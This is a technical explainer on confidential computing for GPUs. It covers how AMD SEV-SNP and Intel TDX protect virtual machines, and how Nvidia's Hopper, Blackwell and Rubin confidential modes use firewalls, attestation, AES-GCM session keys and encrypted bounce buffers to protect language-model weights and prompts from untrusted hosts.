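# Extending trusted execution from host CPUs to GPUs over PCIe

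## Confidential virtual machines and why they exclude devices

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on another party's computer without that party being able to read or alter the program or its data. AMD and Intel build it into their server processors, where it protects whole virtual machines. Nvidia extended it to data-center GPUs in 2023 with the H100, but a GPU can provide this protection only together with a protected virtual machine on the host processor. The two exchange all data over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard bus for attaching devices to a server, and both are designed on the assumption that an attacker may read or alter traffic on that bus.

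A company might fine-tune a language model on medical records and run it on a rented GPU server. The weights are expensive to produce, and the prompts contain patients' details. Even if the company encrypts its network traffic and disks, the weights and prompts are in memory as plaintext while the model runs, and whoever administers the server can copy them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) lists the cloud provider, its administrators and other customers on the same hardware among those who could leak the model or tamper with its answers. Even if the operator is honest, a bug in the provider's software or a stray crash dump can expose a customer's data, often undetectably, according to the article *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*.

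The company usually rents a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs virtual machines, divides the processor's time and memory among them. Conventional processors give privileged software access to everything less privileged, so the hypervisor can read the memory of any virtual machine it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated place to run code that the machine's operator cannot read or alter, and it can prove what code it is running. A confidential VM is a virtual machine protected in this way. The hypervisor still decides when it runs and how much memory it gets, but cannot read or change the contents of that memory. The host processor's support for confidential VMs, the host TEE, is either AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested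 Paging) or Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions).

The company still has to trust the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. For a confidential VM, the TCB includes the processor, some firmware that AMD or Intel has signed, and everything inside the VM, including its operating system. It excludes the hypervisor, the host operating system and the BIOS. The company also needs evidence that the operator has switched the protection on, which it gets through attestation. The platform produces a signed report of its identity, its firmware versions and a hash of the software the VM started with. The company checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates before it sends any weights.

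### Private and shared memory

Both host TEEs rely on memory encryption. On AMD's processors, each memory controller has an encryption engine, and each confidential VM gets its own random key when it boots. Data is encrypted in the memory chips and decrypted when it enters the processor. The VM uses one bit in its page tables to mark each 4-kilobyte page of its memory as private or shared. The processor encrypts private pages with the VM's key. Shared pages remain accessible to the hypervisor and devices, and the VM uses them for all outside communication.

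Encryption stops a hypervisor without the key from reading a private page, but the hypervisor could still overwrite the page with junk or put back an older copy of the ciphertext, and the VM would carry on with corrupted or stale data. AMD (2020) therefore designed SEV-SNP so that a VM reading a private page must either see the value it last wrote there or get an exception.

A structure called the reverse map table enforces this. It has one entry for every page, which records the page's owner and the address inside the VM where it belongs. No software can edit the table directly. To give a VM more memory, the hypervisor issues an instruction that assigns a page to the VM and clears the page's "validated" bit. The VM then accepts the page by issuing another instruction, which sets the bit. From then on, only the VM can write to the page. After translating an address, the processor checks the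 table and blocks the access if the writer does not own the page or if the hypervisor has mapped the page to the wrong address. If the hypervisor swaps in a different physical page without telling the VM, the new page is unvalidated and the VM gets an exception.

AMD's trusted firmware runs on the secure processor, a separate microcontroller on the CPU chip. The firmware helps create and destroy confidential VMs, hashes their initial contents and signs their attestation reports. The signing key is unique to the chip and depends on the firmware version, so a chip running old, vulnerable firmware cannot sign a report as if it had the update.

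Intel does more of this work in software. The TDX module, a program that Intel signs, runs in its own processor mode and from memory that no other software or device can access. The hypervisor must call the module to create or schedule a confidential VM, which Intel calls a trust domain. One bit of each address inside the VM marks the address as private or shared. The hypervisor manages the page tables for shared addresses as usual, but only the module can change those for private addresses. The module also keeps an ownership table so that no private page belongs to two VMs at once. For attestation, the module gathers the measurements, and separate protected Intel software signs them to produce what Intel calls a quote.

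In TDX, the top bits of a physical address carry a key number, which selects the key that the memory controller applies. Intel's processors reserve some of these numbers for confidential VMs and reject them in any address from outside the protected mode, so the hypervisor cannot form a request that would decrypt a private page. Intel (2026) also describes an ownership bit on every cache line, the 64-byte unit in which processors move memory. If the hypervisor reads a private line with a shared key, it gets a fixed pattern, whereas the original SEV-SNP design would return ciphertext. If it overwrites a full line, the write succeeds but clears the bit, and the VM's next read of that line fails. AMD blocks the write instead of detecting it afterward. In both designs, the hypervisor can crash the VM but cannot make it read altered data.

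These protections slow a virtual machine only slightly, and a confidential VM can run a language model without a GPU. When Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on a single Intel processor, TDX added 3 to 7 percent overhead compared with an ordinary virtual machine. The 70-billion-parameter version did not fit in one processor's memory. Spread over two processors, it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, the limit they set for keeping up with a human reader. Models of that size and above need a GPU, which is one of the devices that confidential VMs exclude.

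### How a device and its host reach each other

PCIe devices form a tree. The component at its root, called the root complex, connects them to the processor and system memory and carries traffic in both directions.

The host reaches a device through base address registers (BARs), each of which holds the starting address of a window in the server's address map. When software reads or writes an address inside the window, the root complex turns the access into a PCIe packet and routes it to the device, where it reaches a register or the device's own memory. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) explains how the driver, the software that controls the GPU, uses these windows to write the GPU's page tables and to start work by updating a single register with a pointer to the waiting commands. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can use the same windows to read any data the GPU is working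 on.

Devices use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write system memory without the CPU's help. Bulk data such as model weights travels this way. Unrestricted DMA would let any card read all of the server's memory, so an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) translates the addresses a device uses into physical ones and blocks those that have no mapping. This keeps one customer's device out of another customer's memory. But the hypervisor writes the mappings, so a hostile one could give a device it controls access to a confidential VM's private pages.

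The host TEEs therefore add a check that the hypervisor cannot disable. Under SEV-SNP, the processor checks the reverse map table for DMA as well as for its own accesses. Under TDX, it aborts any DMA request that carries a private key number, and a device that uses a shared key instead receives the fixed pattern. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that a GPU can access a VM's page only if the IOMMU allows the transaction and the VM has marked the page as shared.

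A confidential VM bars every device by default because it has no good reason to trust any of them. The hypervisor chooses which devices to present to the VM and can present a fake one. An administrator can load other firmware onto a real card or replace the card. AMD's threat model therefore treats all PCI devices as malicious and possibly colluding with the hypervisor. Memory encryption would not protect data read by a device, because the encryption engine decrypts data on its way into the processor. If a device could read a private page by ordinary DMA, the contents would cross the PCIe bus as plaintext, which common laboratory bus analyzers can record.

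### Why encrypted I/O works for a disk but not for a GPU

A confidential VM still has to use disks and networks, so it encrypts data before the data leaves private memory. As Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, software in the VM usually encrypts network traffic with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and disk contents with LUKS, the standard Linux disk encryption. It then copies the ciphertext into a buffer in shared memory, and the device fetches it by DMA. The hypervisor can also read the buffer, but the ciphertext reveals little without the keys. Neither device needs to decrypt the data, because a disk only stores and returns bytes, and a network card passes them to a remote computer that can decrypt them.

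A GPU's cores multiply weights and inputs stored as plaintext in the GPU's own memory, so they cannot use ciphertext that only the VM can decrypt. In principle, homomorphic encryption avoids this problem by allowing arithmetic on encrypted data, so the GPU would never hold plaintext weights. However, Chrapek and colleagues report that it increases computation time and data size by up to 10,000 times, and that inference on even simple image-recognition networks takes minutes. It also does not stop a host from corrupting the computation. These limits rule it out for large language models, so the data has to be decrypted on the GPU.

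This makes the GPU part of the TCB. The VM needs to verify the card's identity and agree on keys with it, and the card needs to block host access through its BAR windows. Otherwise the hypervisor could let the GPU decrypt the weights and then read them through a window. The buffer in shared memory remains, now as a bounce buffer that holds encrypted data from one side until the other fetches it.

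### The combined threat model

Nvidia's confidential mode keeps the host TEE's assumptions and adds some about the GPU. Gu and colleagues describe an adversary who may control the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the other devices, and may have physical access to the server. This adversary can record and alter traffic between the CPU and GPU, flash the GPU's firmware, move the card from one VM to another, or reconfigure it through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to administer servers remotely. The CPU, the GPU, their signed firmware and the software inside the confidential VM remain trusted.

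Denial of service is out of scope because the hypervisor schedules the VM and the operator controls the server's power, and encryption cannot prevent either from stopping the model. Attacks that open the chip package are also out of scope. A data-center GPU's high-bandwidth memory is inside the package, connected to the cores through a layer of silicon. Volos and colleagues judged that wiring extremely hard to tap, even for an attacker with physical access to the card, whereas the copper traces between a CPU and its memory modules are easy to snoop on. Gu and colleagues add that an attempt would probably destroy the chip. Nvidia relies on this argument when it leaves the GPU's memory unencrypted.

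Coverage of other attacks is less clear-cut. One goal that Nertney and Mandakolathur list is to protect both PCIe and the server's main memory against interposers, which are devices that an attacker inserts into a bus to listen in. But the host processor is responsible for protecting main memory. AMD excludes attacks that corrupt data on the memory bus of a running machine, and Intel (2026) rates its protection of secrets against physical attack as only partial. AMD also leaves programmers to defend against many side-channel attacks, such as inferring secrets from a program's use of the processor's caches.

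### From research designs to a product

Researchers had worked out much of this before any vendor sold it. Graviton, a 2018 design by Volos and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Lisbon, modified the GPU's command processor, which receives work from the driver, to track who owned each piece of GPU memory and block the driver from accessing it. Emulated on existing Nvidia cards, it had overheads of 17 to 33 percent, mostly from encryption. A year later, Jang, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, changed the host instead of the GPU. Their design, HIX, moved the driver into a TEE on the CPU and locked the PCIe routing once the GPU was running. Overhead averaged 26 percent, also in emulation, but because the GPU was unmodified, their threat model had to exclude physical attacks on the PCIe bus. Nvidia began with a partial version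 on its Ampere-generation A100. Ampere Protected Memory isolated a region of GPU memory and let only one security microcontroller carry data out of it, in encrypted form. Microsoft's *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI* announced a trial that paired these GPUs with protected virtual machines. The scheme kept data secret but not code, and did not guarantee the integrity of either. Closing those gaps required new hardware, which Nvidia added late in the development of the H100.

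## What Nvidia's confidential mode protects inside the GPU

On an H100 in confidential mode, the compute cores work on plaintext, which the card prevents the host from accessing. Hardware blocks anything outside the card from accessing most of the GPU's memory and nearly all of its control registers. Firmware on several small processors inside the GPU sets up these barriers, so protection starts with verifying that the firmware comes from Nvidia.

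### Signed boot through the security processors

Nvidia names these processors in its diagrams but explains little about what each one does, and it keeps their firmware closed. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University inferred the processors' roles by adding logging to Nvidia's open-source kernel driver, intercepting its exchanges with an H100, and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. Their account is well supported for steps that involve the driver, but more speculative for transfers of control between parts of the GPU.

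All three processors are microcontrollers built on the open RISC-V instruction set. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that runs after it. The GPU System Processor (GSP) handles the driver's management requests, such as setting up the hardware and allocating its resources. The Secure Processor (SEC2) verifies and decrypts material from the confidential VM and wipes memory that held secrets. The same kind of microcontroller guarded the A100's protected memory.

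Each stage of startup verifies Nvidia's signature on the next stage before running it. Read-only code built into the FSP checks the FSP's own firmware. Some boards also carry an external Microchip controller, the CEC1736, which checks the same firmware separately. The next stage needs the driver in the confidential VM, because Nvidia ships the GSP's firmware with the driver so that it can update both together. The driver puts a small loader and the full resource manager in shared memory, then sends the FSP the loader's address, hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies the loader and verifies it. The loader reserves some GPU memory, copies the resource manager there, then verifies and starts the resource manager. The GSP and the driver can then agree on encryption keys.

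The hypervisor can overwrite both images while they are in shared memory, but the GPU verifies its own copy, so tampering only makes startup fail. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that hardware prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset. A valid signature does not show that firmware is recent, so an operator could try to load an older signed release with a known flaw. The customer therefore has to compare the versions and hashes in the GPU's attestation report with the ones Nvidia publishes.

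SEC2 comes last in the startup order that an Nvidia engineer gave on the company's developer forum. The GPU hides that step from the driver, so Gu and colleagues could not observe it. Nvidia's accounts differ on which processor switches on confidential mode and produces attestation reports. Its engineers assigned both jobs to the FSP in a 2023 conference talk, while its patents assign them to SEC2. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved functions between processors as the design evolved. They consider the difference harmless, since the customer has to trust both processors anyway. The driver's code suggests that Nvidia kept moving functions in Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, where SEC2 can start the GSP instead of the FSP doing so.

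### The compute protected region

Nvidia adapted its memory isolation from a feature that prevented films from being copied during playback. Its graphics chips could set aside a region of memory for decoded video frames. An engine that read from this region would fault if it then tried to write anywhere else, and only the display hardware could send the frames out. The compute protected region applies the same idea to a customer's code and data.

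In confidential mode, a protected region takes up most of the GPU's memory. One firewall blocks access to it over PCIe, and another blocks access over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. The small remainder of the memory is open to the host and other devices, and can hold data that is already encrypted.

The GPU also confines its compute engines to the protected region, to stop programs on the GPU from writing secrets to memory the host can read. Once a compute engine has accessed the region, any access it makes to memory outside the region causes a fault. Suppose a bug in the medical-records company's software leaves a pointer aimed at a shared page of the server's memory. A kernel (a program that runs on the compute cores) could write patients' details to that page on an ordinary GPU, but the write fails in confidential mode.

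Data instead enters and leaves the protected region through the copy engines, which move blocks of memory and, on the H100, contain encryption hardware. They encrypt data as it leaves the region, and decrypt it and check that nobody has altered it as it enters. They may also be able to copy plaintext within the region or between two places outside it. The GSP also has encryption hardware. SEC2 can only decrypt and verify, so it can bring data into the region but cannot send encrypted data out.

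This isolation rules out some features that large installations use. One is GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the server's main memory. Nvidia (2025) lists it as incompatible with confidential mode in its August 2025 release notes. CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for general computing on GPUs, also loses its functions for importing memory from outside resources.

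When the operator passes the card to another customer, the GPU must erase the region's contents. SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before anything on the bus can read it. SEC2 also wipes individual pages as programs free them. On an ordinary GPU, a copy engine wipes freed pages on the driver's instructions, but a hostile host could alter those instructions on their way to the card, for instance to leave some pages unwiped. In confidential mode, the driver splits a large allocation into chunks and signs the wipe commands for each one. SEC2 checks every signature before it overwrites the memory with zeros.

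### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

The H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory and relies on the chip package to keep physical attackers out. The firewalls are therefore the only barrier between the host and the contents of the protected region, and a flaw in them could expose the model's weights directly. On the host processor, an attacker who gets past the ownership checks may still find only ciphertext. Because its memory is unencrypted, the H100 must also overwrite data to make it unreadable, rather than discard a key as a host processor can for a VM's memory.

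For Blackwell, memory protection depends on the product. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has its memory chips outside the GPU package, where an attacker could reach the wiring. Nvidia states in the same release notes that this card encrypts its traffic with external memory. The B200, which Nvidia builds for the largest models, uses high-bandwidth memory, as the H100 does. Its entry in the notes closely matches the RTX PRO 6000's but does not mention memory encryption.

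Nertney and Mandakolathur refer to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". This is weak evidence against the contrast in the release notes, because the phrase appears in a passage about denial of service and they do not specify which GPUs or which kind of memory they mean. The B200 and its successor, the B300, probably keep plaintext in high-bandwidth memory as the H100 does, although Nvidia does not confirm this in either document.

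### The register firewall

In confidential mode, a hardware filter called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the GPU's control registers, which software normally accesses through BAR0, the first BAR window. The PCIe firewall also blocks the windows through which the host could otherwise reach protected memory. These limits also apply to the driver inside the confidential VM, because its requests reach the GPU over the same bus. When the driver needs to read or write protected memory, it sends the GSP an encrypted request to copy the data.

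Nvidia leaves some registers open so that the operator can still manage the card, but it does not publish a list of them. Gu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that probed an H100 as a hostile host might. It read the whole 16-megabyte BAR0 window 4 bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. They ran it with confidential mode off and then on.

With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a nonzero value, 80.25 percent returned an error code, and the rest returned zero. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero and 0.19 percent returned an error. The number of fields that returned a nonzero value fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, which is 0.02 percent of the total.

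Nvidia has not documented what these 1,042 fields are for. In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues found that BAR0 exposes a pointer that advances whenever the GPU logs a memory fault, so the host can tell when faults occur. They rated the risk low because faults are rare. They asked Nvidia to explain what the remaining fields do and why the operator needs them.

The scan's count of 1,042 is a minimum, because an open register that held zero would look the same as a hidden one. The program also only read registers and did not test whether the host could still write to any of them. Write access matters more for integrity, since a host that can change the GPU's configuration might be able to weaken its other protections.

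The card has other entry points besides the PCIe bus. Technicians can normally use the server's baseboard management controller to update a GPU's firmware and read its temperature and performance counters. Engineers can also attach debugging equipment through an interface called JTAG. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode disable JTAG and give the management controller only anonymous information about the card's health.

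### The three modes and the performance counters

The operator can put the GPU into one of three modes. CC-Off provides none of these protections. CC-On is the full confidential mode. CC-DevTools keeps the encryption and the bounce buffers but turns the performance counters back on. The card stores the setting in a small permanent memory chip, and the operator can change it with a command-line tool or through the server's management interface. The change takes effect only after a reset, which also wipes the GPU's memory, so the operator cannot switch off the protection while a customer's data is still in the GPU.

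In CC-On, the hardware disables its performance counters, which measure how a program behaves on the GPU and help developers find out why it is slow. It does so because the same measurements could help an outsider infer what the GPU is doing. For example, if memory traffic rises with the length of a prompt, someone who can read a counter of that traffic can estimate the length without seeing the text.

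This complicates performance work, because developers who want to profile a program under realistic conditions have to use CC-DevTools, preferably with data that is not secret. In August 2025, Nvidia also listed CUDA's usual function for timing work on the GPU as unsupported in confidential mode. Some AI software relies on such timing to choose the fastest of several versions of a kernel. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes how FlashInfer, a library for running language models, works around this by reading the GPU's global timer register.

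A customer also has to check whether the operator has chosen CC-DevTools. In CC-On, the driver blocks all work until the customer or Nvidia's attestation software sets a "ready" flag, which should happen only after the GPU passes attestation. In CC-DevTools, the flag is already set. Nvidia lists this as a known issue and tells users to attest the GPU before starting work, because attestation detects CC-DevTools and fails. A customer who skipped that step could run a confidential workload with the counters on and get no warning from the driver.

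### Several GPUs in one virtual machine

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at the common precision of two bytes per parameter, and the H100s that Gu and colleagues tested had 80 gigabytes each. Models this large therefore need several GPUs, which constantly exchange data. In Nvidia's HGX H100 and H200 servers, eight GPUs communicate over NVLink through four chips called NVSwitches. An attacker who can intercept traffic at the switches or along the links could read or alter it.

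Gu and colleagues describe how Hopper GPUs could in principle protect this traffic with the encryption they already have. The sending GPU would encrypt the data and write it to the small unprotected part of GPU memory. The receiving GPU would copy the ciphertext from there and decrypt it into its own protected region. This would require separate keys for every pair of GPUs and add extra steps to every transfer. Nvidia decided against it for speed reasons and released Protected PCIe, an eight-GPU mode without NVLink encryption.

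Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves traffic among the GPUs in plaintext. The operator has to assign all eight GPUs and all four switches to a single confidential VM, so no other customer shares the links. The switches become part of the TCB because they handle plaintext, so Nvidia extended attestation to cover their configuration as well as the GPUs'.

These measures do not stop someone with physical access from tapping an NVLink connection. Nvidia encrypts PCIe traffic partly to defeat this kind of attack, so Protected PCIe protects less than the single-GPU mode against an operator willing to open the server. Nvidia supports Protected PCIe only on air-cooled HGX servers with eight GPUs, and only with NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs. Nvidia's profiling tools do not work in this mode.

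Blackwell GPUs have hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Nvidia said this encryption runs at or near the speed of the link. Software support came later. Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted operation with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but in release notes from the same month, Nvidia allowed only one GPU per confidential VM and called the limit temporary. A customer later reported in the forum thread that eight B200s were working together with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

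Nvidia has since included this configuration in its Confidential Containers architecture, a tested combination of hardware and software for running packaged applications in confidential VMs. The architecture's *Release Notes* list the B200, with one or several GPUs, in the first general release (1.0.0) and add the B300 in version 1.1.0.

The oldest configuration, a single H100 per VM, entered early access in July 2023. Nvidia made it generally available with CUDA 12.4. Its *Confidential Compute* page dates the announcement to April 25, 2024. The main configurations since then are listed below.

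| GPUs in one confidential VM | Traffic between GPUs | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | None | Early access July 2023, general April 2024 |
| Eight H100s or H200s (Protected PCIe) | Plaintext | General in 2025, from driver 570 |
| One B200 | None | General by August 2025, with driver 580 |
| One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | None | August 2025, with driver 580 |
| Eight B200s | Encrypted | Working with driver 590, listed in Confidential Containers 1.0.0 |
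| One B300, or eight | Encrypted when there are eight | Listed in Confidential Containers 1.1.0 |

For version 1.0.0, Nvidia lists AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids as hosts. An operator cannot mix confidential and ordinary GPUs in one server under this architecture. If a VM gets more than one GPU, it must get all of them, so the operator cannot divide an eight-GPU server between two customers with four GPUs each. The operator can run several VMs with one GPU each, which Nvidia has supported on Hopper since August 2025.

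In October 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal for developers of frontier AI models who want to rent dedicated servers from cloud providers or other companies (Sina, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). Nvidia says on its product page that the model's owner operates and verifies the machine, and that the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. Nvidia lists this option separately from confidential VMs.

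### Vera Rubin NVL72

At CES in January 2026, Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which it supplies the host processors as well as the GPUs. The rack has 36 Vera CPUs and 72 Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* describes the Vera CPU as an Arm-compatible processor with 88 cores, 1.5 terabytes of memory and confidential computing features. NVLink-C2C, a direct connection between chips, replaces PCIe between CPU and GPU. It carries 1.8 terabytes per second and keeps memory coherent, so the CPU and GPUs have a consistent view of shared data.

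Nvidia presents the rack as a single security domain that covers all GPUs, CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reported that the design encrypts every bus, including the whole NVLink network. Confidential computing could then cover a model far too large for eight GPUs, without the plaintext links that Protected PCIe uses.

The design would also change whom the customer has to trust, because Nvidia is responsible for protecting both the VM and the GPU in an NVL72. That removes AMD or Intel from the TCB, but a single compromise of Nvidia's signing keys or a mistake in shared firmware could affect both the CPU and GPU. Nvidia does not explain on its product page how the Vera CPU isolates a VM or how the chips agree on keys for NVLink-C2C, so outsiders have much less to examine than with SEV-SNP or TDX.

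Nvidia says the Vera Rubin platform is in full production and server makers are delivering systems. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reported on October 1 that the cloud company CoreWeave had made the NVL72 available to its customers.

It is less clear whether those customers can use the rack-wide confidential mode. Nvidia names Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing, but its product page refers readers elsewhere for the supported configurations. Nvidia's release notes for Confidential Containers, up to version 1.1.0, list only Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with AMD and Intel hosts. As of late 2026, Nvidia therefore advertises rack-wide protection on hardware customers can rent, but has yet to include the feature in that tested architecture.

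Nvidia also offers the HGX Rubin NVL8, an eight-GPU system that server makers can pair with either Vera CPUs or x86 processors from AMD or Intel. With an x86 host, confidential computing on Rubin still depends on another company's protection for the VM.

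## Session keys and encrypted bounce buffers

The GPU's firewalls stop the host from reading the protected region, but weights and prompts still have to get there over a bus that an attacker may control. Nvidia's driver, running inside the confidential VM, encrypts them before they leave private memory, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival. The driver and the GPU have to agree on shared keys over that same bus.

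### Agreeing on a master secret

The kernel-mode driver is part of the VM's operating system and controls the card, while the user-mode driver is a library that runs inside each CUDA application. The kernel-mode driver opens a session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The GSP responds for the GPU.

Nvidia's *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023), a patent application, describes this step as a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret without sending it. In the simplest version, both start from two public numbers, a prime p and a base g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, and the GPU picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each raises the number it received to its own secret power, so both get gᵃᵇ mod p. Someone recording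 the bus sees only the two transmitted numbers, and the method relies on the shared secret being hard to compute from them. Patent applications cover possible designs, so details that come only from this one may not match the H100.

A hypervisor could still complete one key exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passed between them. To prevent this, the driver first checks that the GPU's certificate chain leads back to Nvidia. Under SPDM, the GPU also signs the exchange with a key certified by that chain, and the hypervisor cannot forge the signature.

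*Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) reports that the GPU allows only one driver load per boot. The driver therefore stays loaded even when no program is using the GPU. If the driver exits, the GPU locks until the next reset, which erases the keys and the memory. This prevents the hypervisor from opening a new session with a GPU that still holds a customer's weights.

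### What the 44 keys protect

The driver and the GPU each derive the same set of session keys from the master secret. Gu and colleagues count 44 keys on an H100.

| GPU engine | Traffic | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management requests and replies | 2, one for each direction |
| GSP | Memory transfers for the kernel-mode driver | 2, one for each direction |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults, sent to the CPU | 2, one for each type of fault |
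| SEC2 | Commands and data from the CPU | 4, an encryption key and a signing key each for user and kernel mode |
| SEC2 | Commands to wipe memory | 2, one for encryption and one for signing |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk data, commands and completion signals | 32, or four per engine: one for each direction in user mode and in kernel mode |

The encryption keys are for AES-GCM, a cipher that hides data and detects changes to it. The cipher takes a key, the data and an initialization vector (IV), a number that does not have to be secret. In Nvidia's patent application, the key is 256 bits long and the IV 96 bits. The cipher turns the key and IV into a stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the data by exclusive-or (XOR), which flips a data bit wherever the stream has a 1. It also computes an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key, the IV and every bit of the ciphertext.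 The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag it received.

An IV must never repeat under the same key. If messages P₁ and P₂ use the same stream S, an attacker can XOR the two ciphertexts, and the stream cancels out:

(P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An attacker who knows one message can then read the other. A repeated IV also makes it easier to forge tags.

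Using a different key for each direction prevents the driver and the GPU from encrypting messages with the same key and IV. Each numbers the messages it sends, so the first message in one direction could have the same IV as the first in the other. With a single key, the two would share a keystream. Separate keys also stop an attacker from returning the driver's own ciphertext to it as if the GPU had sent it.

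The split between user and kernel mode probably exists to contain a faulty or compromised application. The application's user-mode driver has only the user keys, so it cannot forge the kernel-mode driver's commands, such as changes to the GPU's page tables. But the keys do not separate applications from each other. Gu and colleagues found that, within each mode, all channels (queues for submitting work) on the same copy engine share keys. According to Nvidia's patent application, sharing keys among a VM's applications saves key storage.

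The VM's copies of the keys are in its private memory, so they are only as safe as the host processor's protection.

### A block of weights, there and back

When the medical-records company loads its model, the application asks CUDA to copy the weights from the VM's memory to the GPU's. Devices cannot read the VM's private memory, so the weights have to go through a bounce buffer. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe this route, and Gu and colleagues identify the keys that the user-mode driver obtains for it.

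1. The driver reads a block of weights from private memory. The processor decrypts the block with the VM's memory key as it enters the chip.
2. The driver encrypts the block again, this time with AES-GCM, using the copy engine's user-mode key for data going to the GPU and the next unused IV. It writes the ciphertext to the bounce buffer and the tag to a separate shared buffer.
3. The copy engine fetches both over PCIe by DMA. The hypervisor can read the buffers, and a device on the bus can record the transfer, but both get only ciphertext and the tag.
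4. The copy engine decrypts the block, writes the plaintext to the compute protected region and checks the tag.

The driver repeats this for every block. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 to a VM and counted 17,505 decryption calls. The calls averaged about 517 kilobytes each, which matched the size of the bounce buffer. If blocks going to the GPU are the same size, a 140-gigabyte model takes about 270,000 of them, each with its own IV and tag. The VM encrypts them in software on the CPU, so large transfers are slower than on an ordinary server.

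In the design described in Nvidia's patent application, the copy engine may not have room to hold a whole block while it computes the tag. It therefore writes decrypted data into the protected region of GPU memory as it goes and performs the tag check in step 4 only at the end. If the tags differ, the altered data is already in GPU memory, and the copy engine does not erase it. The drivers must make sure that no program uses the data and that it gets wiped, so integrity depends on their error handling as well as the encryption hardware.

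When the model has produced an answer, the application calls CUDA to copy it back. The copy engine reads the answer from the protected region, encrypts it with its key for data going to the CPU, writes the ciphertext to a bounce buffer, and writes the tag last. The driver checks the tag and decrypts the answer into private memory, where the CPU's memory encryption protects it. The application can then send it to the user over TLS.

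Blackwell GPUs still used bounce buffers in 2025. In its August release notes, Nvidia listed single-GPU confidential mode on both Hopper and the B200 as working "with a Bounce Buffer". Gu and colleagues report that this remained the only supported method in driver version 590.

### The Linux kernel's own bounce buffer

Linux has a general-purpose bounce buffer called SWIOTLB, which it originally used for devices that could not reach all of a computer's memory. In a confidential VM, the kernel puts SWIOTLB in shared memory and automatically copies data through it for ordinary DMA. SWIOTLB does not encrypt the data, so disk and network traffic is safe there only if LUKS or TLS has already encrypted it.

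GPU transfers do not use SWIOTLB. Asad and Grunseid monitored a logging point in the kernel that fires whenever data passes through SWIOTLB. It fired for the VM's virtual disk and network card but never for the GPU. Nvidia's driver instead allocates its own buffers in shared memory and encrypts what it puts there. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud add that on Azure, the driver maps some of these buffers without using the standard Linux DMA functions, so it has to mark those pages as shared itself, with a flag that turns off the VM's memory encryption for them.

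### How counters defeat replay

An attacker who cannot read or alter a message may still be able to resend it. Suppose the hypervisor copies one patient's encrypted record on its way to the GPU and later substitutes it for another patient's in the bounce buffer. The driver encrypted the copied record with the right key, and its tag is genuine. If the GPU accepted it, the model would give an answer about the wrong patient.

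The GPU rejects a replayed message because its IV is out of date. Gu and colleagues explain that each channel keeps one IV for each direction and increments it after every encryption or decryption. In Nvidia's patent application, the GPU keeps its copy in the protected region, where the host cannot reset it. The copy engine decrypts each message with this stored IV, without relying on any IV that arrives with the message, then adds one to the stored IV and saves the new value.

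If the host replays a saved copy of message 41 when the channel has reached message 58, the copy engine uses IV 58, computes a different tag and reports an error. The same check detects when the host drops a message or swaps two, because the next message to arrive has the wrong number.

Channels that share a key also have to avoid using each other's IVs. The patent application suggests dividing the IV's 96 bits into a channel number and a message number, for example to allow 2⁶⁴ channels of 2³² messages each. A channel that sent 10,000 messages a second would run out of message numbers in about five days and need a new channel number.

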